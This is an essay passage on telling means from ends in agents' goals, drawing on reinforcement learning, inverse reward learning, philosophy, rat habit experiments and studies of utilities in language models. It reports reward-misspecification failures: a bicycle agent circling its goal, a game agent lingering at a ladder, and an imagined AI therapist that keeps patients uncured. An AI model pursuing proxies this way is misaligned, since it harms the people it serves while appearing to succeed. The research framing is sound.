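A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. The return of a course of events is the sum of its discounted rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

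Suppose an agent in room A can go to room B or quit. From B, it can quit or go to a goal, which earns a reward of 1. Nothing else earns a reward, and the discount rate is 0.9.

The value function, V, gives the expected return from each state if the agent acts as well as it can from there. V(B) is 1, because the agent can earn the reward on its next step. V(A) is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the reward is one step further away. In general, each available action has a total equal to its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of the current state is the highest of these totals.

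Reward corresponds to terminal value here, and V to instrumental value. Reaching B earns nothing, but B has a value of 1 because of where it leads. Like the worth of penicillin to the brother, this value depends on what causes what. If someone locked the door between B and the goal, V(B) would fall to 0, while the reward for reaching the goal would still be 1. (The match isn't perfect, because V also counts any reward that the agent collects immediately.)

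### Rewarding progress

Agents learn slowly when reward comes only at the end, so engineers often add rewards for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to do this without changing which policy is best. The engineer picks any function P of the states, known as a potential, which must be 0 wherever the task ends. She then adds this amount to the reward for each step:

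γ × P(next state) − P(current state)

These additions cancel out along any path, except for the starting room's term. If the agent goes from A to B to the goal, it gets an extra 0.9 × P(B) − P(A) for the first step and −P(B) for the second, which counts for −0.9 × P(B) after discounting. The total is −P(A), and it is the same if the agent quits in either room. Every policy's return from A therefore falls by P(A), so the policies keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make an inferior policy optimal.

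Here are the rewards in the example before and after shaping with two different potentials:

| Step | Original | P equal to V | P(A) = 0, P(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Quit at A | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| From B to the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quit at B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When P equals V, continuing earns 0 at each step and quitting earns −0.9 or −1. An agent that always takes the step with the highest immediate reward then goes to the goal, just as a planner would with the original rewards. If we read its terminal values off its reward function, it wants only to avoid quitting. With the other potential, the agent seems to want to reach B, and reaching the goal earns nothing.

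We can distinguish the agent with no foresight from a planner by changing the environment. Suppose we lock the door between B and the goal, and offer an extra 0.1 for quitting at A. A planner with the original rewards quits at A. So does a planner with the rewards shaped by V, because quitting at A now earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while going to B and quitting there earns 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. But the agent with no foresight compares only the immediate rewards, 0 for moving to B and −0.8 for quitting, so it goes to B even though B no longer leads to the goal.

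The two planners would behave alike in any environment, so long as the discount rate stays at 0.9. They also give every complete course of events from A the same return, apart from a constant. Their reward functions differ only in how they divide that return among the steps, so they split one utility function in two ways. In the last column, the agent gets 0.9 for reaching B, but a later deduction cancels this if it quits there, so it would be misleading to say that the agent wants B for its own sake.

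An engineer can also give a learner the same information as an expectation. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with value estimates based on the potential. Both make the same updates as they learn, and under a broad category of policies they behave indistinguishably. So an inborn reward for reaching B can have the same effects as an inborn expectation that reaching B will lead to reward, much as different mixtures of belief and desire explained the same choice of lemonade or cocoa.

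### What behaviour reveals about reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues calculate how much an observer could learn from each kind of evidence if she had unlimited data and knew how the agent plans. They group reward functions that would produce the same data. The observer can identify the right group, but she can't use the data to choose within it.

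The groups of reward functions that produce the same behaviour are very large if the agent always acts optimally. In our example, any reward function fits as long as continuing has a higher return than quitting. The penalties for quitting could be 7 and 0.001 instead of 0.9 and 1.

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than one that always acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × A), where A is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, and β measures how reliable the agent is. The more expected return a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it, so an observer who knows β can use the frequency of each mistake to work out how much it loses. She could then rule out the penalties of 7 and 0.001, but not potential-based shaping. She also couldn't tell how the reward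 for an action depends on its result, because the agent's choices depend only on the average reward over the possible results.

This second ambiguity can hide the difference between a means and an end. In the penicillin example, where the sister's chance of living is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it, consider three brothers with these rewards:

| | Drug, she lives | Drug, she dies | No drug, she lives | No drug, she dies |
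|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants her to live | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants to give the drug | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wants her to die despite the drug | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

For all three, giving the drug has an expected reward of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. They will all usually give it and will withhold it by mistake equally often. However long we watched them in these circumstances, we couldn't tell which of them wants his sister to live.

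Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can make the inferred rewards unreliable in a new environment. If the probabilities of an action's results differ there, the old evidence places no limit on the action's average reward. The proof assumes that the reward for a step can depend on the state it leads to. Allowing rewards only for actions would remove the ambiguity, but then we couldn't represent a man who wants his sister to live.

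### Watching an agent in several environments

The same fact suggests that an observer can narrow down the possible reward functions by combining an agent's behaviour in several tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) both find this, as Skalse and colleagues note.

We can see how this works by varying the sister's chances. Suppose the brother knows about each change and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. The table shows how often each brother gives the drug:

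| Chance of living with the drug, and without it | Wants her to live | Wants to give the drug | Wants her to die despite the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 50% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 5% | 95% | nearly 100% |

These three cases determine the first brother's rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. From the frequencies, an observer can calculate how much better he thinks giving the drug is than withholding it, which is 0.6, 0 and −0.6 in the three cases. When the drug's success rate falls by 0.6, giving it becomes worse by 0.6, so her living after treatment must be worth 1 more to him than her dying after it. When her chance of living without treatment rises by 0.6, withholding the drug becomes better by 0.6, so her living must also be worth 1 more to him than her dying if he withholds it. He is indifferent when the drug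 doesn't change her chances, so giving it must be worth nothing to him in itself.

So an observer can tell ends from means by an agent's behaviour if someone can change the link between them and the agent knows about the change. If the brother didn't know, he would keep acting on his old beliefs, and an observer might conclude that he likes giving people penicillin for its own sake.

Potential-based shaping would still go undetected, because it preserves the agent's choices in every environment with the same discount rate, but changing that rate could reveal it. Suppose an agent at A can take a reward of 0.6 instead of going on. At a discount rate of 0.9, going on returns 0.9 under both the original rewards and those shaped with P(B) = 1, so the agent refuses the 0.6 in either case. If we lower the rate to 0.5 without recalculating the rewards, the original return falls to 0.5, but the shaped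 return stays at 0.9 because the shaped reward comes with the first step. Only the agent with the original rewards will then take the 0.6. An engineer can run this test on a machine, but it is hard to run on a person because nobody can easily change a person's discount rate.

### Separating the planner from the reward

These calculations assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. An observer of people doesn't know this, because people plan imperfectly and in ways that nobody has fully described. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider an observer who must infer both the reward function and the planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. They show that many combinations of the two would produce any given policy.

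The agent that walks from A to B to the goal might be maximising its long-run reward, with a reward of 1 at the goal. It might have no foresight and be maximising its immediate reward, with rewards shaped by V. It might be minimising its long-run reward, with a reward of −1 at the goal. Or its planner might produce this policy whatever the rewards are, so they could all be 0. Watching the agent in more environments could rule out the version with no foresight. But it couldn't distinguish an agent that maximises a reward function from one that minimises the function's negative, because the two always behave the same way. Nor could it rule out a planner that ignores rewards, because such a planner exists for any policy, however many environments the policy covers.

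Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward function doesn't pick out the right one. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Since the two together generate the policy, they can't be much simpler than the policy. But once we have a program for the policy, we need to add only a few lines to get a planner that follows it whatever the rewards, and a reward function that is always 0. This combination is almost as simple as any can be. The correct one also has to record which of the agent's actions are mistakes, which can make it more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs further assumptions about the agent's rationality, which behaviour alone can't supply.

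We can reasonably hope to find a person's real wants by looking at how the short program works, but nothing guarantees that the shortest program works them out as an intermediate step. The shortest way to generate her policy may be to list what she wants, describe how she plans, and calculate her actions from these. If so, the combination with no rewards is short only because its program works out her real wants along the way, and we could read them off the intermediate steps.

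Changing the sign of every reward turns the minimising planner into the maximising planner, so the two may describe the same agent in different notation, like Zynda's rescaled beliefs and ordinary probabilities. The planner that ignores rewards is a bigger problem, because it implies that the agent wants nothing.

In practice, researchers assume something about how people plan, for example that they are Boltzmann-rational. This excludes both the minimising planner and the one that ignores rewards. But it also treats any regular mistake as a preference. A man who wants to stop smoking and fails every day would be modelled as wanting to smoke.

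### Preferences that look ahead

We could show people clips of possible behaviour and ask which they prefer, instead of watching what they do. Skalse and colleagues find that preferences among lotteries over complete histories fix the reward function up to its scale, potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards for steps that never occur. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result again, because shaping of this kind adds the same constant to the utility of every history.

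Comparisons between short clips can reveal even more. If people are more likely to choose wrongly when two clips are close in value, following the Boltzmann formula, their choices determine the reward for every possible step exactly. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because they give only the order of the clips, not how far apart they are in value. But this result assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it.

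In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) think that people comparing two clips of behaviour also consider what will happen next. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. One clip has a total penalty of 1 and ends at the left edge of a grid. The other has a penalty of 2 but brings the robot closer to the treasure. The first clip has the higher reward, but most people would prefer the second unless they believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure.

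Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by summing its rewards and adding V of its final state, where V is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. Two people who disagree about what happens at the left edge can have the same reward function and still prefer different clips, because their V's differ.

This model follows from two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries whose prizes are infinite histories. The second is that she imagines some future policy and some way the world works, which together give each clip a lottery over histories, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers its lottery. She must also imagine that the clip does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

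Under these axioms, some reward function and V together represent her preferences among clips. In any such pair, the reward function also represents her preferences over lotteries on infinite histories. So an observer who fits the pair to her choices will learn what she wants even if her beliefs are badly mistaken.

If two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both, so any preference between them must come from the rewards along the way. Potential-based shaping doesn't reintroduce the old ambiguity, because if we shaped the rewards and adjusted V to match, each clip's score would fall by the potential of its first state. That would affect comparisons between clips that start in different states.

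Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought it could leave on one side and reappear on the opposite side, and so gave a high value to all the corners. The learning algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. The algorithm learned more slowly when the differences in V were larger, and faster when the clips in each comparison ended in the same state.

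The simulated people chose according to the model the algorithm assumed, so the experiment doesn't show that real people choose this way. The algorithm would still work for people who considered only the rewards within a clip, because their V would be 0 everywhere. It could fail if people judged each action by how far it fell short of the best one, as W. Bradley Knox and colleagues have proposed. In the example with the two rooms, these shortfalls are 0 for continuing and −0.9 or −1 for quitting, the same as the rewards shaped by V. An agent can safely treat them as rewards if the person's beliefs are correct. But someone who thinks the grid wraps around will approve of moving left at the left edge, and a robot that treats this approval as reward will keep walking into the wall.

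### Treating a means as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how much harm such errors can do. In their opening example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

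A common method of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people judge clips only by the rewards within them. Suppose people also add V to those rewards, and compare pairs of single steps that start from the same state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward function will equal V plus a constant. An agent trained on it would treat being in a good position as the goal. With longer clips, the learned function will mix reward and value.

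Even a slight mixture can have very bad results in the three-state environment they describe. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and an attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move to a terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M, and then it returns to the common state. The agent's task is to maximise its average reward per step.

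For example, let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. The best policy is always to move on, which takes about 102 steps per round and earns an average of 0.97 per step. Since the process never ends, we measure value by how much reward above this average the agent can expect from each state. The last column of the table is a mixture of 95% reward and 5% value:

| State | Reward | Value compared with the common state | Mixture |
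|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent trained on the mixture can earn 3.9 per step by staying at the instrumental goal forever, whereas completing the round earns about 104 every 102 steps, or roughly 1.02 per step. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal, even though the terminal goal is still worth far more than anything else. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

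Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, as long as M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires ε to be less than a third of that share and M to be greater than 9 divided by its square. These bounds are conservative. With a share of 0.05, M must be over 3,600, but 100 was enough in the example. If the agent learns V itself as its reward function, M only has to be slightly more than 1 when ε is 0.01.

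Potential-based shaping with V would not cause this problem, because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. With no discounting, an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would gain and lose V at every step, so it would still lose 1 each time. The mixture adds a share of V on every visit and never subtracts it. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. In one early experiment that Marklund and colleagues recount, an agent learning to steer a bicycle received reward for getting closer to its destination, and learned to ride in circles around it.

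Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment dangerous in this way. The agent can rarely return to states with high reward, and it can easily stay in, or return to, states with high value but low reward. They find both in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with learned rewards stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earned reward whenever a patient resisted a compulsion for a minute, it might keep getting patients to do so and never cure anyone, because a cured patient would stop coming.

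The theorems about bad behaviour apply only to the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards in realistic settings are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and leave a more general theorem to future work. Still, the example shows that confusing a means with an end can matter a great deal even when the evidence doesn't distinguish them. For example, someone may prefer clips in which the robot reaches the instrumental goal only because she expects it to move on from there.

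### Pseudo-terminal goals

An agent that wants something as a means sometimes behaves exactly as if it wanted it as an end. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about when this happens, using a measure of how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it has a goal.

To calculate the measure, researchers choose some variables the agent might care about and consider every utility function over them. They find the function that best predicts the agent's decisions, allowing for some error, and record how much better its predictions are than random guesses. For example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for goal-directedness towards getting the cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

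The theorem applies when some intermediate variables S separate an agent's decisions D from a target T in the causal diagram, so that once we know S, knowing D gives us no more information about T. The agent then looks at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. MacDermott and colleagues call S a pseudo-terminal goal.

The proof constructs a utility function over S that does the same work as the one over T. It assigns to each value s of S the expected utility of the target, given s:

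U_S(s) = the sum, over all values t of T, of P(t | s) × U_T(t)

Because of the condition, the probabilities P(t | s) don't depend on the agent's policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so U_S and U_T predict the same behaviour.

This applies to the woman who wants savings only to buy a house. A slump and a boom are equally likely, and her savings would certainly buy a house in a slump but have only a 1/3 chance of buying one in a boom. If she decides whether to work overtime before learning anything about the market, her decision affects whether she gets a house only through her savings. A house is worth 1 to her, so U_S gives savings a utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Her decisions about overtime fit valuing savings at 2/3 for their own sake just as well as valuing a house at 1.

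The condition fails if she hears a reliable forecast before deciding, because the state of the market then affects both her decision and her chance of getting a house. She might work overtime only when she expects a slump, and we wouldn't predict that from a constant desire for savings. We could restore the condition by including the market in S, but the utility of savings would then be 1 in a slump and 1/3 in a boom. This variation would suggest that she wants savings for the sake of something else.

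MacDermott and colleagues point out that their theorem makes goals easier to detect. An agent pursuing a goal for next week will also seem to have goals for tomorrow, so researchers don't have to trace the agent's effects far into the future. But the theorem also means that researchers who find evidence of one goal can't always tell whether the agent has a further one.

An experiment in the same paper shows that a different goal can fit an agent's behaviour better than its real goal does. The agent moved on a grid with a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to four. The agent's goal-directedness measured against the true reward function fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident, but it stayed between about 32 and 35 when measured against the best-fitting utility function the algorithm could find. The agent always headed for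 the nearest target squares, so it behaved as if only those were rewarded.

The measure also depends on which variables the researchers choose. If they include the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, even that of a robot that only twitches. And the measure describes behaviour only in the circumstances the researchers observe. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might still predict an agent's behaviour after someone intervenes in its environment, while spurious ones might not. If savings could no longer buy a house, the woman would stop working overtime for them, but someone who wanted savings for their own sake would keep working overtime.

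## Networks of goals and tests for which goals are terminal

We can test whether the woman would still work overtime for savings that couldn't buy a house, but this test assumes that each of her wants is a means, an end, or partly both. Some writers reject that assumption because they think a real agent's goals support one another in a network, and that calling some of them terminal is inaccurate.

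### Goals that support one another

John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that ends and means form a continuum. Once we reach an end, it becomes a condition of whatever happens next, so we can ask what it leads to, as we would with a means. He also argued that we can't judge what an end is worth before we know what means it requires. He illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners burn their fingers on the meat, lick them, and like the taste. From then on, they build houses, shut pigs inside, and burn the houses down. Dewey remarks that this would not be absurd if ends had value independently of means.

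A utility function over complete outcomes can explain, without giving up ends, why it is absurd to burn down a house for roast pork. It ranks "pork and no house" below "pork and a house", and a small fire would have produced the second. Like Yudkowsky's black hole, the story counts against evaluating one end in isolation, but it doesn't show that people want nothing for its own sake. Dewey is right that an end we have reached has further consequences, but someone can want a thing for itself and also care what it leads to, as the cook does with her old knife.

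Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, compares foundational values to axioms. Many different sets of statements could serve as the axioms of a theory. For example, any two of the statements "it is raining", "the street is wet" and "the street is wet if and only if it is raining" imply the third, so any two could be the axioms. Goetz thinks a person's preferences likewise form a network with no true foundation, which can settle into any of several stable arrangements. The starting points of an arrangement look like foundations to someone inside it.

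The comparison fits splitting a utility function very well, since we can start from either health and wealth or their average and imbalance. It fits ends and means less well, because a means usually depends on its end and not the other way round. The shopper who learns the chocolate is gone stops wanting her keys, but losing her keys wouldn't make her stop wanting chocolate.

Sometimes two goals support each other. A woman may run to stay fit, and want to stay fit so that she can run. We can use the value function from reinforcement learning to test whether both wants could be purely instrumental. Suppose running leads to fitness, fitness leads to more running, the discount rate is 0.9, and neither earns any reward. The value of running is then 0.9 times the value of fitness, and the value of fitness is 0.9 times the value of running. The value of running must therefore equal 0.81 times itself,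 which is possible only if both values are 0. If each run earns a reward of 1, the value of running is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and the value of fitness is about 4.7.

A planner's goals can therefore form loops, but something in the loop, or something it leads to, has to be worth having for its own sake. People don't do this calculation, so someone might pursue a loop of goals for years without noticing that neither the goals nor anything they lead to is worth having for its own sake.

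*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports the network view with an argument from biology. It holds that evolved agents have many, often inconsistent values, and that no separate part of the mind contains them. These values direct an agent's attention to the kinds of steps that have worked before, so the agent never considers most possible routes to a goal. On this account, neither a person nor a language model has a single utility function that determines everything it does.

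If so, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply to them. But an agent with inconsistent values can still want some things only as means. A man who can't decide between his career and his family may look for his car keys just so he can get to work.

### The marriage example

The LessWrong contributor who questioned the distinction in 2010 gave an example in which he wants to marry his boyfriend, wants to make his boyfriend happy, and believes that marriage would do so. He would still want both if he learned that marriage would make no difference to his boyfriend's happiness, or even that his boyfriend would hate being married, though in the second case the two goals would conflict.

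He thought both wants might serve some further end he hadn't discovered. If there was no such end, he thought he could only look for an acceptable compromise. He suspected that so-called terminal values are just the ones at the edge of whatever part of the network we are looking at. In practice, he used "terminal" as a label for instrumental values he hadn't yet thought about enough.

The commenter who replied some years later concluded from the example that the man has two terminal values, which he has to balance, rather than none. The commenter argued that if the wish to marry survives when marriage no longer makes the boyfriend happy, it was never merely a means to the boyfriend's happiness.

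Suppose the man values his boyfriend's happiness at 3. One version of the man also values being married at 2 in itself, while another places no value on being married in itself.

| Chance that the boyfriend is happy if married, and if not | Advantage of marrying, if marriage is worth 2 in itself | Advantage of marrying, if it is worth 0 in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
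| 0.2 and 0.9 | −0.1 | −2.1 |

When marriage makes no difference to the boyfriend's happiness, only the man who wants marriage for itself still prefers to marry. In the last row, both men decide against marrying. The decision is close for that man, and only he gives up something he wants.

This reply isn't quite enough, though, because a want that survives the loss of one supporting belief may still rest on others. Perhaps the man also thinks that marrying would please his parents or let him stay in the country. The 2 in the table would then stand for those benefits, and we would have to remove his belief in them as well. A want is terminal, at least in part, if some of it would survive the loss of every belief about what satisfying it leads to. Nobody can check every such belief, so the contributor's suspicion is hard to refute in any particular case, but the example doesn't support it either.

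### Early goals and later ones

Richard Ngo thinks the distinction is confused for a different reason. He compares it to sorting genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and terminal ones, which organisms pass on for their own sake. No genes are terminal, but if we treat the genes for chlorophyll in plants that way, we will correctly predict that other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The genes for chlorophyll came early and many later genes depend on them, so evolution can't easily replace them without breaking something else.

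Ngo thinks that human values develop in a similar way. We begin with a few early values and find strategies for serving them. These strategies become goals, which give rise to further strategies. We can then describe which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. He also thinks that people (and future civilisations) form their values while gathering resources, rather than first gathering resources and then spending them on what they really value.

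One biological objection is that individual genes do behave rather like a payload, because a gene that can spread at the expense of others in the same organism will tend to do so. Gene drives, for example, bias inheritance in their own favour. The division into payload and helpers looks less silly if we ask what a gene is for at the level of the gene rather than of evolution as a whole.

A more important objection is that the distinction explains why correcting a belief changes some wants, such as a wish to eat spinach for one's health, but not others, such as a liking for the taste of chocolate. A want that rests on a false or badly supported belief is itself mistaken. Terminal values can conflict with one another, but they can't be mistaken in this way.

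Ngo could reply that health has power over spinach in his scheme, and that nothing comparable has power over the taste of chocolate. But this seems to restate the old distinction in new words, as one of his readers complained.

Readers also doubted that instrumental goals regularly become terminal. Many people do a job for decades without coming to love it. Others love an activity the first time they try it, even though it served no further goal. If Ngo's account were a complete theory of human values, both cases should be rare.

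Another reader compared a mind to a company. The founders hire people to help them, those people hire others, and the company closes departments that stop being useful. But some become hard to close, and occasionally the staff push out the founders. Similarly, someone whose job rewards lying may decide that honesty was only ever a means, and suppress a scruple she has had since childhood. The reader asked whether the founders would press a button that kept the company to its original purpose with no downside. If they would, the tendency of means to become ends is a weakness of minds like ours, and a more rational agent would avoid it.

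Ngo answers that an agent can't create a goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. This needs more argument, because in small problems we can work out a complete plan from a single goal without adding any others, and it is unclear why large problems should be different in kind.

Ngo's account is most convincing as a description of how values change. John Stuart Mill noted in 1861 that people first want money for what it buys and may come to want it for itself. A fixed list of terminal values would miss this change. But a goal's age doesn't determine whether it still depends on a belief. A man who was taught as a child that cold air causes colds may have worn scarves every winter since. Even if he has chosen much of his wardrobe around this habit, he might give up the scarves within a week of learning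 that he was wrong.

### Managed and unmanaged goals

One reply to Ngo proposes replacing "instrumental" and "terminal" with "managed" and "unmanaged". Suppose a process in someone's mind aims at getting caffeine and starts a second process to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken, the first process may settle for tea, and it would be a nuisance if the second kept pushing for a trip to a coffee shop. So a mind needs ways to control such processes, such as limiting the options a process considers or switching it off. A goal controlled in this way is managed, and a goal that no other goal controls is unmanaged. The difference is a matter of degree, though the proposal's author thinks most goals lie near one end or the other.

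Under the proposal, a process that already values honesty and cooperation can also be trusted to help another without close supervision. It may do better work that way, because controls strict enough to block a few bad options tend to block many good ones too. The author bases this on observing himself and other people, so it is a suggestion about psychology, not an established finding.

The new terms describe something real, but they classify goals differently from the old ones, because whether one goal controls another is a separate question from whether it is the reason for pursuing the other. A dieter may want chocolate for its taste but keep that want under strict control, which makes the want both terminal and managed. A want can also be instrumental and poorly managed, as when someone keeps hunting for a receipt long after forgetting what she needed it for.

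### Changing a belief or removing a payoff

The replies to the marriage and gene examples imply a test for whether an agent pursues X for the sake of Y. We can convince the agent that X no longer leads to Y, or make Y worthless to it, while leaving everything else unchanged. If the agent drops X, X was a means to Y. If it continues to pursue X with less enthusiasm, X was partly a means to Y. An observer who watches a Boltzmann-rational agent in several environments uses the same idea.

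The test is useless when nobody can vary the link between two goals. The woman who is certain that no one could own a house without money in the bank can't make a choice that would separate those goals. We could ask her to imagine owning a house with an empty account, but her answer would depend on how well she could imagine it. In other cases the link isn't causal. Winning a race consists in finishing ahead of everyone else, so no change of belief could separate the two, and a runner probably doesn't want either one for the sake of the other.

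It can also be hard to hold everything else fixed. A volunteer who learns that her charity has wasted its money may quit because she wanted only to help its clients, or because the news has made her too miserable to care about anything for a while.

Another difficulty is that an agent can keep doing something it wants neither as a means nor as an end. Goetz retells a story, which may not be true, about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested when he moved left and bored when he moved right. By the end of the term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he hadn't noticed. Suppose he goes to the same corner the next term, when a new class pays no attention to where he stands. Goetz thinks there is no right answer about whether this is a preference or a bias. By the test as stated, standing in the corner would count as one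 of the professor's ends.

### Lever pressing after the food has lost its worth

Psychologists have met the same difficulty in experiments with rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls in both experiments. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

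During the main test, pressing the lever produced no food. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, explains why experimenters do this. If the lever still delivered food, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now has an unpleasant result. Without food, it can rely only on what it learned before, so a rat that presses less must have connected the lever with the food, and the food with its current value. Experimenters usually lower that value by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, or by letting the rat eat its fill.

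Experimenters can also change the link between pressing and food without changing the food. On an omission schedule, food arrives when the rat refrains from pressing, and pressing delays or prevents it. Nelson notes that this can greatly reduce pressing, which suggests that rats learn what their actions cause.

But rats don't always adjust. In a study Adams published in 1980, rats trained for five days to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In one session every press earned a pellet, and in four half-hour sessions a pellet became available about once a minute. Adams then paired the pellets with illness. In the test without food, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. They pressed less when pressing produced pellets again, so they had acquired the aversion but hadn't used it to guide their pressing during the test. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the same pattern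 in rats that had learned to press different levers in response to different signals.

According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers have repeatedly found, in animals and in people, that actions respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. The course of learning may not be that simple. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* tested rats after different amounts of training by letting them eat their fill of the food they had worked for. Rats with 16 training sessions then pressed the lever less, but rats with two sessions, eight sessions or extended training did not.

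If a rat keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its worth, the pressing would count as terminal under the simple test. But it would be odd to conclude that training makes rats value pressing levers for its own sake. Psychologists call such pressing a habit, meaning that a cue triggers it regardless of the result. Nelson gives the example of a person who flicks a light switch on entering a dark room despite knowing that the light is broken. The person isn't trying to get light from that switch and doesn't value flicking switches for its own sake.

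We could often tell a habit from an end by blocking the usual action. An agent that wants something will usually look for another way to get it, whereas a habit consists only of the usual action. If someone puts a cupboard in the professor's favourite corner and he asks someone to move it, he probably likes standing there. If he lectures happily from somewhere else, his old position was a habit.

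Nelson's experiments suggest that habits form as an animal settles into a steady rate of pressing. When he changed how often rewards came, or how large they were, even rats with long training became sensitive again to the food's value. Exposing rats to amphetamine before training made their pressing become habitual earlier. The same action can therefore be a means at one time and a habit at another, depending partly on brain processes that an observer could not see from the pressing rate.

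### Means and ends in language models

Researchers have also looked for instrumental values in language models, mostly by asking them to choose between descriptions of the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them pick one. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

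P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the standardised gap between the averages into a probability between 0 and 1. The larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

To look for instrumental values, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states, and the probability that each starting state leads to each final state. For example, suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting leads to one 20% of the time. If a model's utility is 1 for a promotion and 0 for no promotion, and it values hard work and coasting only for their results, its utilities for them should be 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers fitted rewards to the two final states to reproduce all four utilities as closely as possible, and called the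 remaining error the instrumentality loss.

This loss fell substantially as models became more capable. It was much higher when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that, for instance, hard work made a promotion less likely. They concluded that larger models value some states as means to an end.

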